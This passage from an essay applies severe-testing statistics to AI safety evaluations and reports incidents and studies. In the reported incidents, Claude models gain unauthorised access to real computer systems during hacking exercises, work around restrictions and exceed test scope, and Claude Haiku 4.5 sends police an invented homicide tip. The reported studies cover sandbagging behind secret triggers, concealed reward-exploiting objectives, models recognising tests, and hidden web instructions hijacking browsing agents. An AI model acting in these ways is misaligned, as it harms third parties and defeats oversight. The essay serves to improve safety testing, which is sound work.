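The guess matters more for Kaur's other calculation, which estimates each suite's power to detect that one model is safer than another. Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of tests in which one model had a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, and counted how often a standard significance test at the 5% level detected the difference. The test detected it 14.9% of the time with a suite the size of XSTest, 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with SafetyBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than twelve times the 299 needed to show that a single model's rate is at most 1%.

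Comparing two models' failure rates is harder because both counts vary by chance and the difference between the rates is small. Suppose an older model fails 3 times in 520 trials and its successor doesn't fail in 520 trials. The successor's result is good evidence that its failure rate is below 0.6%. But if the two models had the same failure rate, all three failures would still come from the older one about one time in eight, so the same data are weak evidence of an improvement.

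### A calculation from a system card

Published results often lack the numbers needed for these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives enough detail for a rough calculation. The two are configurations of one model, which Anthropic released in September. One test used 300 election-related prompts that violate the company's usage policy. On claude.ai, with the default system prompt, the model's harmless rate was 100%.

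If each prompt counts as one trial, the test found no failures in 300 trials. The claim "p ≤ 1%" passes with a severity of 0.951, "p ≤ 0.5%" with 0.778 and "p ≤ 0.1%" with 0.259. The test therefore supports the claim that the model responds harmfully to at most about 1 in 100 prompts like these. A model that responded harmfully to 1 in 430 would have had an even chance of the same result.

The same table lists a harmless rate of 99.67%, with a margin of ±0.66 percentage points, for the model run through the company's programming interface without a system prompt. The 100% has no margin, possibly because the usual formula gives zero when every trial has the same outcome. A clean result on 300 prompts is still compatible with a harmless rate as low as 99.0%, so the missing margin doesn't mean that the perfect score is the more certain of the two. The comparison also doesn't show that the system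 prompt helped, since the two scores probably differ by a single response.

(That is also an inference, because the table doesn't specify how many responses Anthropic scored per prompt. One harmful response in 300 would give 99.67%. But an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, has a refusal rate of 0.17% on the 300 harmless prompts, which is half of 1 in 300, so that model probably answered each prompt more than once.)

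Another clean result in the card has an explicit count, but the right trial unit isn't obvious. Anthropic tested whether instructions hidden in web content could hijack the model while it used a browser. There were 110 scenarios with 10 attempts in each, and no attack succeeded with the strongest safeguards on. Treating the 1,100 attempts as independent trials supports an upper limit of 0.27% on the rate of successful attacks, while treating each scenario as one trial raises that limit to 2.7%. The results without safeguards suggest that 2.7% is closer to the right limit. There, 29 attempts succeeded, all within 10 scenarios, whereas independent attempts with the same success rate would have succeeded in about 26 scenarios.

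### When the test would have to be impossibly large

Suppose a system fails on average once in 100,000 trials. It would pass a test of 520 trials 99.5% of the time, but it would have a 99.4% chance of failing at least once over the next 520,000 uses. This may not matter if the failure only annoys someone, but a developer may want a limit far below 1 in 100,000 for a failure that could kill people.

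Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software, where a common target for the most critical flight systems was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could show that software met such a target. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running in parallel.

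One proposed way around this was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 hours, all three would fail together only about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected to the assumption of independence. Experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and measuring how often they fail together, to the accuracy needed, would take as much testing as before.

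Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). According to their Bayesian calculation, someone who starts with almost no information and then sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They thought that combining testing with other evidence, such as good engineering practice or the structure of the system, would help, but not by nearly enough to support the most extreme targets.

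Trials of a language model are much cheaper than flight hours, so testing can support claims of lower failure rates, but there is still a limit. Kaur assumes that budgets allow at most 100,000 approximately independent trials. If none failed, they would support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 33,000. A laboratory could probably run more trials than that for short prompts with automatic grading, but would run far fewer for day-long agent tasks that people have to review.

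A developer who can't run enough trials should at least publish the upper limit on the failure rate that the trials support. For harms that are probably too rare to test this way, Kaur proposes that the developer state explicitly that clean results can't certify the system, and present whatever other evidence it is relying on. Littlewood and Strigini's argument is a reason not to expect too much of that other evidence either.

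Another option is to make failures more common in the test than in use. Suppose that hostile prompts make a certain failure at least 100 times as likely as ordinary prompts do. If 2,995 trials with hostile prompts produce no such failure, they support a limit of 0.1% on its rate for those prompts, and therefore a limit of 0.001% for ordinary use. The factor of 100 needs separate evidence, and it doesn't apply to failures that hostile prompts don't provoke.

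Deployment also produces trials, and three million monitored uses without a failure would support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate. But the developer gets that evidence only after exposing people to the risk, and only if the monitoring would have caught a failure.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Several recent methods try to measure a rare failure rate without waiting for failures to occur by chance. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a form of importance sampling in which the tester creates an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful responses. The tester samples this version's responses to a given prompt and weights each one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half of the unsafe model's responses are harmful, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less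 likely to produce them, the estimate for the original model is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 responses without a failure would only support an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model, so they don't need a second one. They use the model's internal activity to identify partly written responses that look more likely to end in the failure, and periodically shift effort towards them. In their experiments, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

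These methods can still return zero, and that result needs as much scrutiny as any other clean result. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One existing method searches for inputs that trigger the failure, and for the rarest failures it often finds none and so estimates the probability as zero. It would probably have given zero whether the behaviour was impossible or just very rare, so the zero is poor evidence of impossibility. Importance sampling can also miss failures. If the original model has a way of failing that the unsafe version seldom shows, 500 samples may contain no example of it, and the estimate will be too low with nothing in the results to reveal the error.

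Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They observe that a prompt that doesn't produce a harmful response on one try may produce one on the two-hundredth. They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour in one sampled response its elicitation probability. A set of prompts can produce no failures in a test and still contain a few with worryingly high elicitation probabilities.

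The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in the test, either by sampling many responses or, for a specific output, by reading its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
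4. Follow the line beyond the data. To forecast the worst prompt in 100,000, find the score at which S is 1 in 100,000 and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution, which contains the most dangerous prompts. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of large samples follow one of three patterns, and the line corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

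Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, then compared each forecast with the true value. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

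Underestimates matter most for safety, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. The conclusion that the worst prompt was no worse than forecast would therefore have been wrong in about a third of these tests. On that record, it passes with a severity of roughly 0.66, well short of 0.95. A claim that left a margin above the forecast would pass with higher severity.

The assumed shape of the tail makes a large difference. Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of a line to the ten highest. From the same test data, its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. In real use nobody would have the larger set of prompts to show which assumption was better, so a severity calculated from either method depends on its assumption about the tail being right.

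They also checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, using new prompts from the same source as the old ones. They expect it to extend to billions of prompts by extrapolating only slightly further along the line. That may be true for harmful requests that differ by degrees, but it is doubtful for a failure with a distinct cause.

For the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no instance in which a model sabotaged safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they caution that they might have missed a model inclined to sabotage, because it might act only when highly confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger.

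Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 contains such a trigger, that the model always fails on these prompts, and that the test has 1,000 prompts. There is a 90% chance that no prompt in the test contains the trigger. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and the fitted line is the same as for a model with no trigger. The 1,000 clean trials support an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate with a severity of 0.095, and extrapolation does not raise that severity for this kind of failure.

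## Judging a test that found one or a few failures

A clean result can support a limit on the failure rate, but it can't refute one, since no other result would be less favourable to the conclusion that the rate is above the limit. Refutation becomes possible once a tester has recorded a failure. To refute a claimed limit of p0, the tester has to infer the denial, "p > p0", with high severity. After x failures, that severity is:

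SEV(p > p0) = P(X ≤ x − 1; p0)

If a test of 1,000 trials finds one failure, the denial of the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 has a severity of about 0.368. This is the probability of seeing no failures at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, or 0.999^1,000. If the test finds two failures, the severity is the probability of seeing at most one at that rate, which is about 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736. The table extends this sum to more failures and gives the limits that each result supports with a severity of 0.95.

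| Failures in 1,000 | SEV(p > 0.1%) | SEV(p ≤ 0.1%) | Rate is above | Rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.632 | – | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.264 | 0.005% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.080 | 0.036% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.920 | 0.019 | 0.082% | 0.77% |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.004 | 0.137% | 0.91% |

If the tester wants a severity of 0.95 before calling the claim refuted, it takes four failures to refute it. Three are not enough, even though they amount to three times the claimed rate, because a system that only just met the claim would show three or more failures in about 8% of such tests.

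### Why the formula stops at x − 1

The formula leaves out results with exactly x failures because they are no less favourable than the observed result. Including them would raise the severity for three failures from 0.920 to 0.981, and the result would seem to refute the claim.

The problem with counting ties is clearer when a test finds no failures. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would complete 1,000 trials without a failure 99% of the time. If ties counted, 1,000 trials without a failure would therefore be strong evidence that the rate is above 1 in 100,000, with a severity of 0.99.

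Leaving ties out is also why the two severities in each row of the table add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability of exactly the observed count, which is 0.368 after one failure but only 0.015 after four. Because severities describe the test rather than the probability that each claim is true, a sum below 1 is not an arithmetic error. It shows that some results are poor evidence in both directions.

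Some statisticians prefer the mid-p, which counts half the probability of getting exactly the observed number of failures. It would raise the severity for three failures to just over 0.950, enough to refute the claim. But a tester who rejected the claim at three or more failures would have an 8% chance of rejecting it when it was exactly true, rather than the intended 5%. The strict rule errs in the developer's favour, and with counts this small the two rules will sometimes give different verdicts.

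### When one failure is enough

A single failure refutes the claim if the test was small enough. With one failure in n planned trials, the severity of "p > p0" is (1 − p0)^n. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is at least 0.95 only if n is 51 or less. A system that met the claim would have at most about a 5% chance of failing even once in a test that small.

| Failures | Most trials at which they refute "p ≤ 0.1%" | Observed rate |
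|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 1.96% |
| 2 | 355 | 0.56% |
| 3 | 818 | 0.37% |
| 4 | 1,367 | 0.29% |
| 5 | 1,971 | 0.25% |

For a claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, the trial numbers are about ten times larger. The last column falls because the failure count varies proportionally less in a larger sample. A single failure refutes the claim only if the observed rate is nearly 20 times the claimed rate, but with five failures, two and a half times is enough.

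The observed failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials the tester planned to run. If the system fails only on the 40th of 1,000 planned trials, the result is one failure in 1,000, and a critic can't stop counting at the 40th trial and report one failure in 40.

A reviewer who treats any failure as a refutation penalizes developers for testing thoroughly. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed rate. The system will fail at least once in about 10% of tests with 1,000 trials, and in 63% of tests with 10,000. Mayo makes a similar complaint about people who say that all models are false and therefore consider them already falsified. Someone who always infers that a hypothesis is false will also do so when it is true, so the inference fails even the weak severity requirement.

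If a test finds one failure in 1,000 trials, we can conclude that the failure rate is above about 0.005% and at most about 0.47%, each with a severity of 0.95. The upper limit is more than 90 times the lower one, and the claimed 0.1% is well inside the range. The claim "p ≤ 0.1%" passes with a severity of only 0.264, even though the observed rate matches the claimed rate exactly. With no failures, the upper limit would have been 0.30% and there would have been no lower limit.

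A tester who needs a firmer answer has to run more trials. Suppose the failure leads to a second test of 5,000 fresh trials. Ten or more failures would refute the claimed 0.1% with a severity of at least 0.95, and no failures or one would support it at the same level. Two to nine failures would do neither. The tester should leave the original failure out of the new count, because without it there would have been no second test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the second test will almost certainly refute the claim, but if it is 0.2%, the chance is only about 54%.

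### Falsification when nothing is impossible

A single failure deductively falsifies the claim that the system never does X. No result can deductively falsify the claim that the system has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing X on each trial, because even 1,000 failures in 1,000 trials would be logically possible, though extremely improbable, if that claim were true.

Mayo's *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), a chapter of *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, argues that most interesting scientific hypotheses are like the second claim. Scientists can seldom refute them by logic alone, so they need rules for deciding when to count a hypothesis as false. Mayo's *Mementos for Excursion 2 Tour II* summarizes the severe tester's rule, which is to infer that a hypothesis is false when that conclusion has passed a severe test. The calculations above treat the developer's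 claim the same way.

To assess severity, we group results by how favourable they are to the claim and add up the probabilities of a whole group. Mayo points out that we can't reject a hypothesis just because the data are very improbable under it, since almost any result is improbable if described in enough detail. Suppose a test of 1,000 trials produces one failure, on trial 417. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability of that exact sequence is about 1 in 2,700, even though one failure somewhere in 1,000 trials is what we would expect at that rate.

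Popper saw the difficulty too. He accepted that extremely rare events happen, but said they are not "reproducible at will". On his account, scientists falsify a probability estimate when they find deviations from it that they can reproduce. Fisher similarly denied that an "isolated record" of a significant result was enough to establish a genuine effect.

For a claimed failure rate, the deviation to reproduce is an excess of failures over the number expected at that rate. If a system's failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, about one in 53 tests of 1,000 trials each will show four or more failures. One such result could be bad luck, especially if somebody searched many tests for the worst one. The chance of two tests in a row both showing four or more failures is about 1 in 2,800.

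How strictly to apply Fisher's rule here is debatable. A test of 1,000 trials already involves a lot of repetition, and four failures in it support an inference better than one striking observation does. But all 1,000 trials may share a fault, such as a mistake in the test software, that neither a severity calculated from them nor a repeat with the same software would reveal. A second test is most useful if another team runs it with its own prompts and code, and since automated trials are cheap, there is usually little excuse for not running one.

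#### Falsifying hypotheses and kuru

Popper used the term "falsifying hypothesis" for a hypothesis that scientists infer in order to refute another. Here, the falsifying hypothesis is that the failure rate is above 1 in 1,000, which would refute the developer's claim. This hypothesis goes beyond the data because it concerns trials that nobody has run, so it needs evidence of its own. Mayo concludes that a falsificationist can't also be a strict deductivist, as Popper wanted to be, because refuting one claim requires an inductive inference to another.

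Her example from biology is kuru, a fatal brain disease that was widespread among the Fore people of New Guinea in the 1960s. They probably caught it by eating the brains of dead relatives at funerals, and it nearly disappeared after the custom ended. Biologists at the time held that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Stanley Prusiner repeatedly found protein but no nucleic acid in his preparations of the agent behind diseases of this type, and he at first thought he had made a mistake.

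The result persisted. Treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria, such as boiling and ultraviolet light, left the agent infectious, while substances that destroy proteins disabled it. Experimenters also transmitted the disease to animals. Together these results supported the falsifying hypothesis that a protein, which Prusiner named a prion, can transmit disease by itself. That hypothesis contradicts the claim that all infectious agents contain nucleic acid.

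The old claim was universal, like "the system never does X", so a single exception was enough to refute it, but establishing that the exception was real took years of work. Similarly, one real failure of an AI system refutes "never", but a single log entry may be a false alarm by the detector.

#### Which assumption to blame

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem noticed that a failed prediction never counts against one hypothesis alone. Scientists derive a prediction from a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so the failure shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Four failures in 1,000 trials contradict the developer's claim only if the model behind the calculation is right, including its assumption that the trials are independent.

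Suppose the 1,000 trials were 250 prompts with four sampled responses each, and all four failures came from one prompt. The system might fail every time on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A test of 250 prompts would then include no bad prompts 78% of the time and otherwise produce at least four failures. The severity of "p > 0.1%" is therefore 0.78 rather than 0.98, and the result no longer refutes the claim.

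Duhem thought scientists had to rely on good sense to decide which assumption to give up. Mayo is more optimistic, because experimenters can often test the assumptions separately. The prion researchers did this when they used treatments known to attack nucleic acids and others known to attack proteins. A tester can start by checking which prompts failed. If 1,000 trials used 1,000 different prompts and the failures came from four unrelated ones, clustering is a much less likely explanation.

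### Reproducing a failure on the same prompt

After a surprising failure, the natural next step is to run the same prompt again. Suppose a system fails on a prompt and then fails in 16 of 20 more runs. If its failure rate on that prompt were 50%, it would fail fewer than 16 times in 20 runs with probability 0.994. The claim that it fails on this prompt more than half the time therefore passes with severity 0.994, and nobody could reasonably attribute the first failure to chance.

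But all 20 runs used one prompt, which the tester chose because the system had already failed on it, so they are no evidence that the system fails often on other prompts. If prompts like this one make up a millionth of what users send, failing on every one of them adds only about one in a million to the overall failure rate. The reproduced failure refutes the claim that the system never fails, and any claim that it is reliable on this prompt, but it doesn't refute a claimed overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

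The reverse also happens. Suppose a system fails at random on 1% of trials, whatever the prompt. A tester who reruns a failing prompt 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no further failure. The developer might then dismiss the original failure as a fluke, although the system fails ten times as often as claimed. Popper's demand for reproducibility is therefore easy to misapply to failure rates. To refute an overall rate, a tester has to reproduce the excess of failures across a fresh sample of prompts, whether or not any one of those prompts fails twice.

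Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) contains both kinds of evidence. It describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models online. A search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

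Anthropic also edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, an article on the security news site Security Affairs, reports that replications of the incidents produced severely harmful actions 82% of the time. The rate was roughly 31–33% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

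Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. This doesn't conflict with the 82%, because the two rates measure different things. The 82% comes from situations that the company rebuilt from known failures, while the 1 in 120 million comes from a deliberately broad collection of transcripts. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity for this failure, since only 9.2 million showed enough sign of internet access for a second look. Neither figure is the rate at which a model breaks into a real system when it is online by mistake during a hacking exercise. To estimate that rate, a tester would have to count all the exercises with the misconfiguration, including those in which the model did no harm.

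### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned it to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

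The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had exploited software flaws or worked around restrictions.

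The incident refutes the claim that Claude Haiku 4.5 never sends false information to the police, because one exception is enough to refute a universal claim. The text of the submission is on record, and both the company and the police accept that it happened. The incident also refutes the claim that the company's monitoring promptly catches every such action, since the monitoring took ten weeks to catch this one.

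It is less clear that the model disobeyed its instructions. They banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". It is arguable whether a false murder tip is "destructive". Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. One run is little evidence for or against that view, but if a failure means sending false information to a real police force, this run counts as a failure whatever the explanation.

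Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the press accounts, because they describe one run and don't give the total number of runs. The incident supports only the conclusion that the rate is above zero. The next table shows how much the limits on the rate vary with the total. Each limit passes with a severity of 0.95, assuming the runs were independent and this was the only such failure among them.

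| Runs, if the total were | Rate is above | Rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 980 | 1 in 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 | 1 in 211 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 19.5 million | 1 in 211,000 |

The tip would refute a claimed limit of 1 in 1,000 if there had been 50 runs, but if there had been a million, it would be part of a record that strongly supported that limit. The figures in the "at most" column are also valid only if somebody checked every run for similar submissions. Those in the "above" column don't require this, because any failures the company overlooked would only raise the true count.

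Even a published total would need interpretation. Most webpages have no form for murder tips, so a model that filled in every such form it found might still do so in only a tiny fraction of runs on random pages. Someone who runs a tip line would want to know how often the model submits a false tip once it reaches the form. The denominator for that rate is the number of runs that reached such a form, which could be as low as one.

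A report of a different incident does include the total number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, this supports two claims about the failure rate for that set-up, that it is above 11% and that it is at most 34%, each with a severity of 0.95. The claim that the rate is above 10% passes with a severity of 0.976, so anyone who had claimed a rate of at most 10% would have to withdraw that claim.

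## Checking that the test could have detected a failure

The calculations so far assume a perfect detector. In practice the detector, meaning the person, program or other model that decides which trials were failures, misses some failures and raises some false alarms. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when failures may have been missed, and a refutation is weaker when some of the counted failures may be false alarms.

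### Missed failures

Let s be the share of failures that the detector catches. A system with a failure rate of p1 then produces a recorded failure on each trial with probability s × p1, so the severity after n clean trials is:

SEV(p ≤ p1) = 1 − (1 − s·p1)^n

With a perfect detector, 299 clean trials are just enough to support a limit of 1% at a severity of 0.95. Weaker detectors do worse:

| Share caught (s) | SEV(p ≤ 1%) after 299 clean trials | Limit at severity 0.95 | Clean trials needed to support 1% |
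|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 0.9 | 0.933 | 1.1% | 332 |
| 0.5 | 0.777 | 2.0% | 598 |
| 0.1 | 0.259 | 10.0% | 2,995 |

The rule of three becomes 3/(s × n). A tester who knows s can make up for a weak detector by running more trials, but if s is zero, the severity is zero for any n.

The formula also treats s as a fixed number, although it depends on which failures the system produces. Suppose half of a system's harmful answers are in English and half are in a language that the grading model handles badly, so it catches all of the English ones and none of the others. Then s is 0.5. If the developer trains the system to stop producing the harmful English answers, s falls to zero for the new version, and every test will find no failures. Extra trials lower the limit only for the kinds of failure that the detector can detect.

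### False alarms

A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless trials has a 63.2% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 trials of a system that never fails. A single unconfirmed flag therefore doesn't refute even the claim that the system never fails.

A tester checking a claimed rate has to allow for the flags that a system within the limit would produce. If f is the false-alarm rate, each trial produces a flag with probability s·p + f·(1 − p). Four failures in 1,000 trials refuted a claimed limit of 0.1% with a severity of 0.98, but that calculation assumed no false alarms. If f is also 0.1% and the detector catches every failure, a system exactly at the limit produces flags at a rate of about 0.2%. Four flags then support "p > 0.1%" with a severity of only 0.86, and the tester needs six to reach 0.95.

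False alarms are the easier problem to fix, because a person can read four flagged transcripts in an afternoon. Missed failures are somewhere among the other 996. A stricter grader that flags borderline cases will usually catch more real failures and raise more false alarms, so a sensible arrangement is to set the detector to flag too much and have people check every flag. (The reviewers then become part of the detector, and any real failure they wave through lowers s.)

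### Measuring the detector

To estimate s, a tester needs known failures, so they run the same test on the real system and on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw.

Say the control produces 50 known failures and the detector catches 45. The best estimate of s is 90%, but 50 failures is a small sample. The claim that s is above 80% passes with a severity of 0.952, so 80% is the safer figure to use. With 1,000 clean trials of the real system, using 80% raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.30%, which assumes perfect detection, to 0.37%. This increase is small, and the control is useful mainly because it rules out an s of 10%.

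Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for s. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to detect whether other models' reasoning mentioned being tested. The detector was 95% accurate on 400 examples, but that figure combines misses and false alarms. If 5% of the examples in a sample were failures, a detector that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate.

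A control checks only the parts of the test it goes through. Giving the grader transcripts of known failures shows whether the grader recognises a failure, but not whether the prompts would have provoked one. To check both, the tester has to run the flawed system through the whole procedure.

Kaur proposes measuring two rates for the whole procedure. The first, q1, is the probability that the procedure draws out the harm from a system with an unacceptable risk, and the second, q0, is the same probability for an acceptable system. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-team campaign has a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1. A campaign that finds nothing is then nine times as probable with an acceptable system as with an unacceptable one. If q0 were 0.85 instead, it would be only 1.5 times as probable, and five such campaigns in a row that found nothing would distinguish acceptable from unacceptable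 systems less well than one such result from the first campaign. If both rates were 0.9, finding nothing would be equally probable with either system, so it would not help tell them apart.

In that last case, severity can't be calculated for the claim that the system is acceptable, even though an unacceptable system would have produced a hit 90% of the time. Severity counts only results that are less favourable to the claim, and when a procedure produces hits equally often on both kinds of system, a hit is no less favourable than a miss. A q0 of 0.85 is more troublesome. Hits are then slightly less favourable than misses, so the severity is 0.9, but that number doesn't show that an acceptable system would also have produced a hit 85% of the time. The clean result fits the claim badly, which is a problem under Mayo's first condition, S-1. A tester who reports severity for a procedure like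 this should report q0 beside it.

Red teaming is commonly summarized by an attack success rate, which leaves out q0. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. Measuring q0 is harder because it requires a reference model that really is acceptable. An upper limit on q0 is still useful because it gives a lower limit on how well the procedure discriminates.

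Kaur also warns against miscounting trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, and q1 and q0 are rates per campaign. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different expert or a new random seed.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

In a blind audit, the positive control tests the investigators as well as their tools. Researchers train a flaw into a model and ask a team to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the model had an objective of exploiting errors in its own reward and had been trained to conceal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, the most this result supports with a severity of 0.95 is the claim that the success rate is above about 25%.

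Sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test, matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that did not sandbag as well as models that did, so the exercise also tested for false alarms.

A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were sound, but the red team gave two of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, that it hoped would look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. The blue team didn't know how the models had been made, but it had full access to them, the test transcripts, and a weaker model known to be sound. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts,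 try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

The table gives the blue team's credence that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
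| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the team was right only about Oak, and the task it suspected most was one on which Oak performed normally. Cedar was the only model it was confident enough to recommend for deployment. In the second phase it correctly flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but it reversed its correct judgment of Oak, so it was right about two of the five models.

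In each phase, the team caught one of the two flawed models. It also flagged all three sound models in the first phase and two of the three in the second. Taken at face value, these counts put q0 above q1, so a flag would be a mild sign that a model was sound. Five models are far too few to establish that. Catching one of two is compatible with almost any detection rate between 3% and 97%, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from the exercise. It does show that a capable team with weeks of working time and full access can confidently clear a flawed model or flag a sound one. A clean verdict from a similar audit should carry little weight until someone has measured how often such audits succeed.

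Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes improved the sound models too. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training before measuring dangerous abilities, which avoids the need for a detector. They caution, though, that sandbagging that depends on a planted trigger may be easier to undo than other kinds.

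Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent, which let them repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with the best of the additional tools.

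If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, at least one of seven runs would find the behaviour about 95% of the time. But the chance depends heavily on the behaviour. The agent with chat access found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 run of 16, and at that rate at least one of seven runs would find it about 36% of the time. Success also varied with the method used to train the flaw into the model, from 22.2% to 51.3% when averaged over the tools. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to a flaw of unknown type. All 56 models had a planted flaw and the agent always had to make ten guesses, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these figures.

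Nobody knows whether planted flaws are harder or easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that a narrowly trained flaw leaves clearer traces than one that develops diffusely, in which case their success rates overstate how often auditors would find natural flaws. In the sandbagging exercise, however, a red team was trying to defeat the auditors, so an accidental flaw might be easier to catch.

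### When a model recognises the test

A test result can mislead even when the detector catches every failure, if the system fails less often in tests than in use. Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial developer's family scored highest.

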